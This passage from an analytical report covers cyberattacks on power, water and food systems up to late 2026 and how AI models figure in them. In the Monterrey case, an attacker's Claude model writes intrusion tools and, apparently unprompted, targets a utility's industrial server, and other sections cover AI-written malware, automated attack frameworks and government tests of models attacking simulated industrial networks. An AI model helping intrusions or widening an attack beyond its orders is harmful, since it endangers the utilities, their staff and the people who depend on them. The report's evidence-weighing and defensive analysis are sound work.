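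A British case is better confirmed but much smaller. A power plant went offline for four days in July 2026, with no noticeable effect on national supply. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, acknowledged a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator". A newspaper's unnamed sources blamed Iranian hackers (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The government has not disclosed how the attackers got in or why the repair took four days.

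Parts of Israel lost electricity on the evening of 26 November 2026, probably because of an ordinary fault rather than a cyberattack. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) repeated an unconfirmed newspaper report of a cyberattack, with a headline asking whether Iran was responsible. According to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026), the national utility said a short circuit had caused the outage, which lasted about 20 minutes.

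In early December, pro-Russian hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda. Residents were using the site to cope with long power cuts caused by Russian strikes (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

### Why no cyberattack has caused a long national blackout

The cascade that cut power across Spain and Portugal in April 2025 required several problems to coincide. An attacker would have to create such a combination, or recognise one and act in time. Reversemode (2025), a security blog, argues that the outages in Ukraine stayed local because interconnected grids are extremely hard to bring down in a cascade. Shutting down a country's grid would take detailed knowledge of its power lines, backups and emergency plans.

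Making the blackout last is harder still. Iberia had power back within a day, with help from its neighbours. To keep a country dark for a week, an attacker would have to break equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep interfering while engineers tried to restart the grid. Slowik's analysis of the 2016 attack suggests that Sandworm tried to break such equipment but got it wrong. Such attacks are probably difficult in large part because they require knowledge of how the grid physically works.

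Fear of retaliation may also explain why cyberattacks have caused so few outages, and Ukraine is the best place to test this. Russia has bombed Ukraine's grid openly since 2022, so its hackers had little reason to hold back, yet the public record contains only one confirmed cyber-caused outage from those years. This suggests that difficulty is a major reason such outages are rare. The evidence is limited, however, because a country with missiles may not bother to develop a slower and less reliable way of cutting the power.

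Deterrence explains more between countries that are not at war. China has apparently held access to American networks for years without using it to cut the power. But someone tried to wreck energy equipment in Poland, a NATO member, in midwinter, and the UK and EU took more than six months to jointly assign blame in public and impose sanctions. A government watching this might decide that sabotage carries a fairly light penalty, at least when it fails.

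Manual recovery helps explain why outages were short, but not why there were so few. Ukraine restored power manually in 2015 and 2016, and Polish operators limited the effect of the turbine shutdown. A grid with fewer field crews than Ukraine's could take longer to recover, and manual switching cannot restore a burned-out transformer.

Some attacks never become public, or do so late. Mandiant publicly reported the 2022 outage 13 months after it happened. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about three-quarters were linked to hostile states, according to Holyrood. Those incidents span every sector and some may have had no physical effect, but they far outnumber the detailed public reports. A government could hide a stopped turbine, but not a national blackout lasting days. At most it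 could hide the cause, and a blackout that large attracts investigators, as Iberia's did. Secrecy therefore makes the count of small attacks unreliable, but it does little to explain why no huge attack has been recorded.

No cyberattack has caused a long blackout, and the main reasons seem to be that such attacks are difficult and that operators can restore power manually. Deterrence probably also helps in peacetime, though nobody can measure how much.

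Hackers have not caused a long national blackout in the 11 years since the first Ukrainian attack. This is good evidence that such blackouts are not common, but the period is too short to show whether they happen once every 20 years or never. If hackers caused one somewhere in the world every 20 years on average, with the same chance each year, there would still be a 58% chance of seeing none in 11 years. If the average were once every four years, the chance would be about 6%.

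The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant. Better AI could increase it gradually, and a war between the United States and China could increase it suddenly by removing much of the restraint on both sides. The attacks since 2015 provide little evidence of how well either country's grid would hold up in such a war.

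## Recorded attacks on water and food systems

In July 2026, hackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states. In October, they sabotaged refrigeration at about 700 French food businesses. Both campaigns reached far more sites than any known cyberattack on a power grid, but most of the sites were small and many recovered within hours or days.

### The 2026 campaign against US water systems

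Seven US agencies, including the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, issued the first public warning on 7 April, some weeks into the war that began in February between Iran and the United States and Israel. They reported that hackers affiliated with Iran had been tampering with programmable logic controllers (PLCs) since at least March. The victims included water utilities, energy companies and local governments, and a few lost money or had to interrupt their work. FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the aim as disruption, probably in response to the war.

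The agencies added details to the warning on 22 July. At one site, the intruders had left a controller's normal functions in place but overridden the instructions that kept equipment within safe limits. The agencies also found that intruders had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without operators knowing.

A few days later, an operator in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, found on a Monday morning that the pump at the water treatment plant had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, asked residents to save water and drew on a tank in the town. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that they restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. They learned of the attack only after talking to the state's IT staff.

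Hackers disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities in one week, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). One of the communities, Maple Plain, briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told customers to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight, and New Jersey and Michigan had outages.

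Two federal alerts on 30 July described the effects in general terms. CISA (2026) reported that attackers had targeted utilities of all sizes and locked operators out of their controllers. Some utilities had issued boil-water notices or had to run their equipment manually for a sustained period. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists loss of pressure and flooding. The severity depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. According to McLaughlin, the attackers did not compromise the water itself.

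The known size of the campaign grew for a month. On 30 July, the FBI knew of seven affected states. A week later, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cited unnamed sources for the higher count. In late August, CISA gave the first national figure: more than 100 systems in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these utilities in its headline, but CISA's statement, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, describes malicious activity "targeting" over 100 "systems". One utility can own several systems, and an attacker can target a system without disrupting it, so the number of utilities that lost any service may be well below 100.

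The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the attackers reached fewer than one in a thousand, even if each of the 100 targets belonged to a different utility. Still, Rob Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he could not recall another attack with operational effects on so many targets at once.

### One weakness at many sites

The attackers targeted controllers that were open to the internet without adequate protection, including some that still had their factory passwords, and do not seem to have needed a new software flaw. CISA warned that even a utility with a mature security programme could have such a controller, because a supplier may have installed an internet connection that is missing from the utility's records.

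Contractors also spread the weakness from one utility to another. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had given several victims similar network set-ups, which could let an attacker who breached one customer breach others in the same way. This is a common-cause failure, since the utilities share a flaw in how contractors set up their networks. A supplier to US water utilities also had a data breach and advised its customers to change their passwords. The FBI told the company that the attack was opportunistic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*.

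Small utilities have good reasons to connect their equipment, since one or two people may have to look after every pump and tank in a town. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept his system unconnected because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise. Somebody therefore has to drive out to check the equipment.

The towns attacked in July shared a weakness but had separate water supplies, which kept the attacks from becoming a regional emergency. Braham had its own tank and crew, so a failure in Maple Plain did not lower Braham's water pressure. Power grids lack this separation between towns.

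### Who was responsible, and whether AI helped

The US agencies blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for the activity from March to July, but did so before the attacks in Minnesota. Neither alert of 30 July identifies the attackers. By mid-August, the US government had not officially assigned blame and no group had claimed responsibility, though one anonymous expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, published by the think tank CSIS, called the attacks Iranian. Two days later, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, still described Iran-linked groups as suspects.

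The case against Iran has since strengthened. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on 4 December that the hackers behind the earlier US water attacks had begun a new campaign against water and energy companies in the US and the UK. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which described the campaign, identified them as CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies tie to the Revolutionary Guards. It found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety. Iran routinely denies such operations. The timing, the targets and the group's history make Iran the most likely culprit, but the public evidence about the July attacks is still thin.

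Nobody has publicly established that AI played any part in the US water campaign. The alerts of 30 July do not mention it, and hackers do not need an AI model to enter a controller that has a factory password. CyberAv3ngers carried out a similar campaign in 2023, when models were far weaker. The attackers may still have used AI to write tools or understand unfamiliar control programs, as the intruder in Monterrey did with that utility's network. An investigator who sees only the commands that reached a controller would have trouble telling whether AI was used.

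### Earlier attacks on water

In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that a hacker had entered the computers of the water plant in Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000. It is the best-known reported attack on a water plant, though it may not have been an attack. The intruder had supposedly raised the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that plants use in small amounts to make water less acidic, to more than 100 times the normal level. An operator saw the cursor moving and reversed the change at once. Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the problem first.

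Two years later, the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the affair a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it by accident. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started it. These statements don't rule out a hacker, but they make Oldsmar, an often-cited example, poor evidence that hackers have tried to poison a city.

In a better-documented case in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made it display an anti-Israel message. The group targeted equipment with Israeli-made parts during the war between Israel and Hamas. Staff switched to manual operation and customers kept their water. The wider campaign compromised at least 75 devices, according to US agencies. A similar attack in the west of Ireland that December left about 180 homes on a small private water scheme without water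 for two days.

Between 2023 and 2026, the group could keep gaining access the same way because many utilities still had unprotected controllers. If the US agencies and Palo Alto Networks attributed the attacks correctly, the group also became more willing to interfere with the equipment.

In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, on the west coast of Norway, and it stayed open for about four hours. This released around 500 extra litres a second, or 7.2 million litres in total. Nobody was hurt, because the riverbed below the dam could carry some 20,000 litres a second. Norway's security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers in August, and its head, Beate Gangås, said operations like this one aim to spread fear. The hackers may have chosen a harmless target on purpose, or this may have been the only dam they could get into.

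### Attacks on food companies' office systems

The most expensive attacks on food supplies have mostly gone through ordinary office computers. JBS, the world's largest meat company, discovered on 30 May 2021 that criminals had put ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, on servers supporting its North American and Australian operations. The company stopped work at its US beef plants. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that meatpackers across the country slaughtered 22% fewer cattle on 1 June than a week earlier. JBS had all its plants running again by 3 June, said it had lost less than a day's production worldwide, and paid the criminals $11 million.

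United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, took longer to recover. It found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut down the affected systems. Its warehouses still had food, but the company could not process orders normally, and some shops ran short. On 26 June, it announced that it had restored electronic ordering and invoicing. It later estimated that the attack had cost it $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in net income, before any insurance payment.

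Neither attack broke any machines, and the attackers did not need to know how the industrial processes worked. Lost sales overstate the harm to the public because many customers bought the same groceries elsewhere.

### Attacks on refrigeration

The attack in Israel mentioned earlier, in which an intruder destroyed a food producer's refrigeration compressors, is the clearest case of an attack breaking food machinery. *Iranian cyber operations enter most dangerous phase*, a timeline from the security company Anomali, dates what is probably the same attack to 25 May 2026, during a ceasefire. It attributes the destruction to a front for the Revolutionary Guards that manipulated the plant's controllers without using malware. Antivirus software, which looks for malicious programs, would offer little protection against someone misusing legitimate controls. Repairs also take longer than after a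 lockout, because a plant can reload a controller from a backup but has to buy and install new compressors.

The French attack on the night of 11 October did damage at many more sites and apparently took less skill. Hackers overrode the temperature controls on commercial fridges and freezers, and by morning supermarket staff were throwing out spoiled meat and melted ice cream. Experts thought the attack had been easy, partly because some units were obsolete or ran outdated software (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*). One supermarket owner guessed the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros. A total of €30 million would average about €43,000 for each of the 700 victims, which is believable for a shop's chilled stock and repairs.

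Cyberattacks that France blames on Iran made some refrigerators so hot that they caught fire. French authorities counted at least 15 fires (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). The victims included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives. The same hackers also caused moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric plants.

These fires weaken the argument that a lack of engineering knowledge keeps most attackers from breaking equipment. It takes no such knowledge to understand what happens when a freezer heats up, and the hackers may not even have expected the fires. The argument is more convincing for power stations and water treatment plants, where separate safety systems can stop a simple bad command from doing damage. Attackers may not need much knowledge to damage equipment that lacks such protection.

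A second wave followed on 2 November. Retailers said someone had remotely set their freezers to 50°C (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). The attacks affected more than 50 shops in Belgium and reached at least 11 European countries. Victims included British meat suppliers and three sites of the French national blood service. A Belgian installation company said its affected units needed physical modifications as well as new software. Many devices in both waves were discontinued models that no longer received security updates.

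France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, the Revolutionary Guards unit that US agencies consider to be the same group as CyberAv3ngers. France's published evidence includes traces of Farsi text, and tools and servers that the hackers had used to scout other industrial equipment. The French report did not cover the November wave, but The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) attributes the European attacks to the same unit. On the day of the second wave, Belgium's cybersecurity agency said it did not yet know whether the attackers had used AI, though it thought AI was partly responsible for a recent rise in incidents generally.

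### Many small targets, and some large ones

Sabotage at 700 businesses did not leave France short of food. *A new cold war* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the October victims included 150 to 200 Intermarché and nearly 100 Coopérative U supermarkets. Intermarché has well over 1,500 shops in France, so the great majority of them kept their chilled food. People whose usual shop had closed its fridges could go to another or buy tinned food.

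Food producers also use different equipment from one another and mostly do not depend on each other minute by minute. To cause a national shortage, an attacker would have to stop many of them for longer than stocks last.

This protection weakens where a few companies handle most of a product. If one of 1,000 equal bakeries closes, the others can replace its bread by baking 0.1% more each, but if one of four equal meat companies closes, the other three have to produce a third more and may lack the staff or machinery. Four companies slaughter roughly 85% of the grain-fattened cattle in the United States, which is why an attack on JBS alone showed up in the national figures. The stoppage lasted only a few days, and meat already in cold storage covered the gap. A stoppage of several weeks would have been much harder to absorb.

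Where production is this concentrated, accidents and high prices have caused worse disruption than hackers have. In February 2022, the manufacturer Abbott closed an American infant-formula factory over possible bacterial contamination, and parents across the country struggled to find formula for months. A storm flooded the factory less than two weeks after it reopened in June. In September 2021, high gas prices led a company to halt two British fertiliser plants that supplied about 60% of the country's commercial carbon dioxide. Slaughterhouses use the gas to stun animals and packers use it to keep food fresh, so the government paid to restart production.

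Food supply can also be concentrated locally. Hackers disrupted the British grocer Co-op in spring 2025. Shoppers in most cities could use a rival, but Co-op is the main food shop on some Scottish islands, so the company had to give its shops there priority for deliveries.

Competing companies may also share software, refrigeration equipment or a maintenance contractor. The French victims included rival chains and independent butchers, and the weakness in their controls mattered more than who owned the shops. Counting owners would therefore make the food supply look safer from cyberattack than it is.

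### Typical harm, and what goes unreported

Known attacks on water systems have usually disrupted a small community for a few hours. If all 1,700 people in Braham had gone without water for two hours, the total would have been 3,400 person-hours, which overstates the harm because the town had a tank. The boil-water notice after Richmond's winter power cut came to more than 26 million person-hours, about 7,700 times as much. Some of the July attacks were surely worse than Braham's, but even 100 attacks, each ten times as bad as the Braham estimate, would total 3.4 million person-hours, about an eighth of Richmond's total. The known harm from attacks on food systems has mostly been financial.

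A better total would require knowing how many people lost water and for how long. CISA asks utilities to include the number of people affected when they report an incident, but the national figure it gave in August was a count of systems. Musheno's charts of the campaign rely partly on press reports. Lee knew of victims outside the water sector, and an unnamed state official told McLaughlin there was concern that the attacks had also affected energy and transport.

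The records can also make the danger look larger than it is. Oldsmar became famous because of a press conference, and activist groups have an incentive to exaggerate. Serious disruptions are harder to hide than minor ones, so publicly known attacks are probably worse than average.

A single attack on a small utility can look just like an equipment failure. Braham's operator found a machine that had stopped, and Clayton County first detected a pump station failure. Investigators recognised a campaign because dozens of utilities had trouble in the same few days. If the hackers had attacked one town a month, some of those towns might have replaced a controller and never reported an attack.

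## Cases in which attackers used AI

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on a supplier of water, power or food is the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. The intruder took office records and tried but failed to reach the utility's industrial equipment. Investigators can rarely tell from a stopped pump whether an attacker used an AI model, but in this case the attacker's conversations with the model were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*.

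### The Monterrey intrusion

The utility was one of several victims in a campaign against Mexican public bodies that ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* states that Gambit waited until 10 April to publish its full report so that the victims had time to respond. Gambit asked Dragos to help with the utility's case, and Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them attack programs that AI had written.

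The attacker used techniques that were already public, with help from two companies' models. Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed.

A person still directed the campaign. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reports more than 1,000 prompts to Claude over its course, or around 20 a day. According to Expert Insights, about three-quarters of the attacker's command activity on victims' machines was AI-assisted.

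The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Within hours, Claude identified a server that links the office to the industrial equipment and lets staff monitor and control that equipment. Claude rated the server a valuable target, researched the product and ran an automated attempt to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no further sign that the attacker had entered the operational technology (OT). But the attacker took about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids, according to the security company SOCRadar.

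Accounts differ on how many organisations the attacker breached. VPNCentral reports nine government organisations, while ThaiCERT reports at least ten agencies, including a financial institution. These figures agree if the financial institution is the tenth. Dragos counts 11 government organisations plus the water utility, which is harder to reconcile with the other two counts. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Their denials don't directly address the utility case, for which Dragos could study the attacker's own files.

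### How independently the model acted

Dragos has described how independently Claude acted in two ways. In its technical article, Dragos writes that the attacker ordered Claude to explore the office network, and that Claude came across the industrial link while doing so. On the download page for the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos puts more emphasis on "what the AI did without being asked", saying that Claude identified the industrial systems and began working on a way in without any prompting about them.

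Both descriptions can be true, because the attacker chose the victim and gave a broad order, and Claude then chose a target the attacker had not mentioned. Claude showed initiative, but this falls far short of an AI breaking into a utility by itself. Dragos says its investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure. The download page also advertises the company's products, which may explain its stronger wording.

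Dragos judges that the models made the control systems easier to notice but added no new industrial capability. The company also calls the route that Claude developed "viable", which seems too strong because the attackers did not get past the login.

A model that points out control systems to intruders could still matter a great deal, because far more hackers break into office networks than go after OT. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' office networks, and one in 100 recognises the route to the control systems and tries it. That would be ten attempts. If a model points out the route to all 1,000 and one in ten tries it, there would be 100. The extra intruders would know no more about pumps than before, so most of their attempts might end as the one in Monterrey did. But a utility with a weaker login would face ten times as many attempts.

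### ZionSiphon, malware that did not work

The ZionSiphon malware shows that an AI model may contribute little when its user doesn't understand the plant. The security company Darktrace published an analysis of it on 16 April 2026. According to Security Affairs' *Inside ZionSiphon*, the malware's makers intended it to change water pressure and raise chlorine to unsafe levels at Israeli treatment and desalination plants, but a flaw made it ineffective "for now", which suggested that fixing that one flaw could make it dangerous.

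Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, disagreed and dismissed the malware as "hype", CyberScoop reported. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, he accepts that a small fix would get the program past its first error, but says the rest would fail too. The program looks for desalination software under names that don't exist, and tries to change chlorine settings in files that don't exist either. Wylie thinks a language model probably guessed them. Making the malware work would take months of research into the process and the particular victim, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

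ZionSiphon is better evidence that a lack of process knowledge is a barrier to attackers than its first programming error would suggest, because its developers not only had trouble with the code but also knew almost nothing about the plants. If they used an AI model, it made up the missing details.

The claim that AI wrote ZionSiphon is plausible but unproven. Language models often make up names, but a careless person can too. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* says only that AI may have helped, and describes the malware as a prototype, perhaps meant partly to frighten people. More importantly, DomainTools and Dragos agree that the malware could not have worked as intended.

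Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and would normally gain from making such malware sound dangerous, so its dismissal carries some extra weight. However, it also uses the article to direct readers to its research on Voltzite, its name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon and that it considers a far more pressing concern.

### Newer cases involving industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned of an "active threat" to a series of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Siemens. The most targeted sectors included energy, water, and food and agriculture (gHale, 2026, *Siemens PLC a Threat Target*). Unlike the Monterrey intruder, these attackers targeted controllers from the start.

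Reports differ on how far the attackers had got. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, describes unidentified hackers who were scouting American installations and developing their capabilities with AI-generated scripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) says attackers were "deploying" such scripts against exposed controllers. In their advisory, the agencies wrote that exploiting poorly protected controllers "could lead to" disruption, safety incidents or damaged equipment. The advisory is good evidence that attackers want to use AI to attack controllers, but the harm in that passage is hypothetical.

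Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group that attacked water controllers in 2023, had moved its AI use from personal chatbot accounts to its own servers, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). At the end of October, the group was still targeting programmable logic controllers, and it had begun probing the firewalls that often protect operational technology in Israel, Jordan and four Gulf states.

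France blames the October refrigerator attacks on a Revolutionary Guards unit to which the group probably belongs, but Recorded Future had not independently connected the servers it was watching to those attacks. The group uses AI and, if governments are right about who it is, has also broken equipment. Nobody has published evidence that AI helped it do so, or that AI helped with the July attacks on US water systems.

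### The official warnings of late 2026

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that governments reported in autumn 2026 involved software that officials call agentic offensive frameworks. The operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, carries them out and uses the results to choose what to try next, often against many targets at once. Security testers built many of these tools to check their clients' defences. The best known is ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried it after 8 October, but copies kept spreading.

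Three agencies issued warnings within two weeks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) on 1 December, and the FBI issued a notice on 5 December.

| Warning | What it counted | Sectors named | Role of people | Effects reported |
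|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | "A marked rise" since September | "Multiple sectors" | People or agents could continue an intrusion after the first break-in | Some downtime, some footholds in networks |
| CISA | "Numerous" incidents | Federal, state and local government; critical infrastructure in general | AI agents automate stages of the attack | Intrusions |
| FBI | Campaigns since at least October | Government, law enforcement and other infrastructure; energy among ARTEX's targets | People direct largely automated tools | Data theft |

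None of the three said how many incidents there were. CISA did not separate attempts from actual break-ins (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026), and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). The FBI published 102 internet addresses connected with the activity but named no victims (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026).

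*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the FBI's list of ARTEX targets, which includes energy but not water or food. The FBI did not say how many of the targets were grid operators, and an attack on an energy company may reach only its email and accounts. Published accounts of the three warnings describe no case in which an attacker used these frameworks to reach a plant's controls.

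The three agencies agree that AI has made attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques. The NCSC said the tools give the typical attacker no new capability, while the FBI said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. Both can be true if AI gives novices abilities that professionals already had. The agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be, because CISA's alert refers readers to the other two agencies' work, and all three may have been describing some of the same incidents.

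According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks in the campaigns that investigators had documented. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese group using ARTEX had targeted more than 200 organisations in October, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft described another Chinese group that in several cases gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

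Companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, Greig reports. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising AI in a particular case, but it covers every kind of business, and causes other than AI may have contributed.

All this is evidence that AI has increased two terms in the formula for expected harm, the number of attempts and perhaps the chance of access, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a physical effect. The NCSC seems to expect the worst attacks to come later. Its November news release, *Cyber chief*, forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. On 1 December, the agency told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved a difficult hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

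### Why AI use is hard to detect

Gambit could reconstruct the Monterrey intrusion because the attacker was careless with the logs. A more careful attacker who used the same models in the same way might have left only some stolen files and a list of failed logins, which someone working without AI could also have produced.

AI use is easier to detect when the AI makes mistakes. Wylie suspected a language model because ZionSiphon was full of names that did not exist, and he would have had less reason to suspect one if the names had been right. The public record therefore probably overrepresents AI failures relative to successes, and we should be wary of concluding from ZionSiphon that AI-written industrial malware doesn't work.

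The frameworks of autumn 2026 are easier to spot because they make many attempts quickly. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC called this activity noisy but warned that future tools may be quieter. Model companies can also watch for misuse of their own services, and in 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it connected to CyberAv3ngers. Companies can't monitor their models this way when attackers run open models on their own computers.

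The public record could show no increase in AI-enabled attacks even if they became much more common. Suppose AI plays a part in 20 attacks on utilities one year, and investigators find clear evidence of this in 10% of them. The next year it plays a part in 80, but attackers are more careful and the share falls to 2.5%. The public record would show two cases in each year.

Counts can also rise because security teams get better at recognising attacks. After the FBI published the signs of ARTEX in November, teams may have recognised attacks that they would earlier have attributed to ordinary hackers. Counts of the tool itself don't settle whether attacks increased. Recorded Future found nearly 3,000 servers running ARTEX, twice as many as a month earlier. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 publicly exposed ARTEX control pages between June and late November, but notes that researchers and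 legitimate testers run some of them.

Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell security products or advice. They have the access and skill to investigate, and Dragos' treatment of ZionSiphon shows that they don't always exaggerate. But they choose which cases to publish, and an intrusion in which AI made no difference is less newsworthy. Agencies have less commercial motive, but they also publish less. They have some good reasons to withhold details, which could embarrass a victim or help the next attacker, but outsiders then can't check how an agency decided that AI was involved.

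Even clear proof that an attacker used AI wouldn't show how much difference it made. At Monterrey, the model's most distinctive contribution was identifying the industrial server, and we can't know whether the attacker would have found it anyway. The program from the Polish attacks was probably made with AI, but experienced programmers could also have written it without AI, though their version might have carried traces of their style.

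## Tests of AI models on simulated industrial networks

Researchers can run an attack on a simulated network many times, with and without AI models, which they can't do with a real attack such as the Monterrey intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has used a simulated network to count how often models succeed at a seven-step attack on industrial controls. At the start of 2026, the best models typically completed one step. By May, one model had completed all seven in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

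### How a cyber range test works

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attack or defence without touching real systems. Experts fill AISI's ranges with computers, services and security flaws, arranged so that each step of an attack leads to the next, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The AI model being tested starts with a foothold inside the network, as though someone had already broken in. It works through a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the simulated computers and returns the results.

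The run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. On these ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The testers record how many steps the model completed and whether it finished the attack. They repeat the run, often ten times, because the same model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

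AISI also sets shorter tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such tasks are too simple to evaluate advanced AI and poorly represent the monitoring a real attacker would face.

### Cooling Tower

In Cooling Tower, the seven-step industrial range, an attacker has to get through ordinary office IT before reaching the control system. AISI first compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never more than three, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Models did better on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, where the best run completed 22 steps.

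In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, but could not finish the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the office IT, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

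In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives no breakdown of the seven failed attempts on Cooling Tower, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office computers or the industrial controls were the harder part.

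Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the rate were 30%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders.

The improvement in skill may also have been smaller than the jump from one step to seven suggests. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each step and stops at its first failure. With a 57% chance per step, it would complete 1.3 steps on average and finish the attack 2% of the time. With an 84% chance per step, it would finish 30% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a moderate gain in reliability can still greatly raise the chance of completing any long chain of steps.

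### Stronger models and better-protected networks

The office-IT stage that stopped earlier models has probably become easier for AI models since May. In December, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger protection and no planted route for the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The NCSC's advice of 1 December drew on this hacking test.

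Zero Energy represents a research company and has no industrial equipment. Its computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

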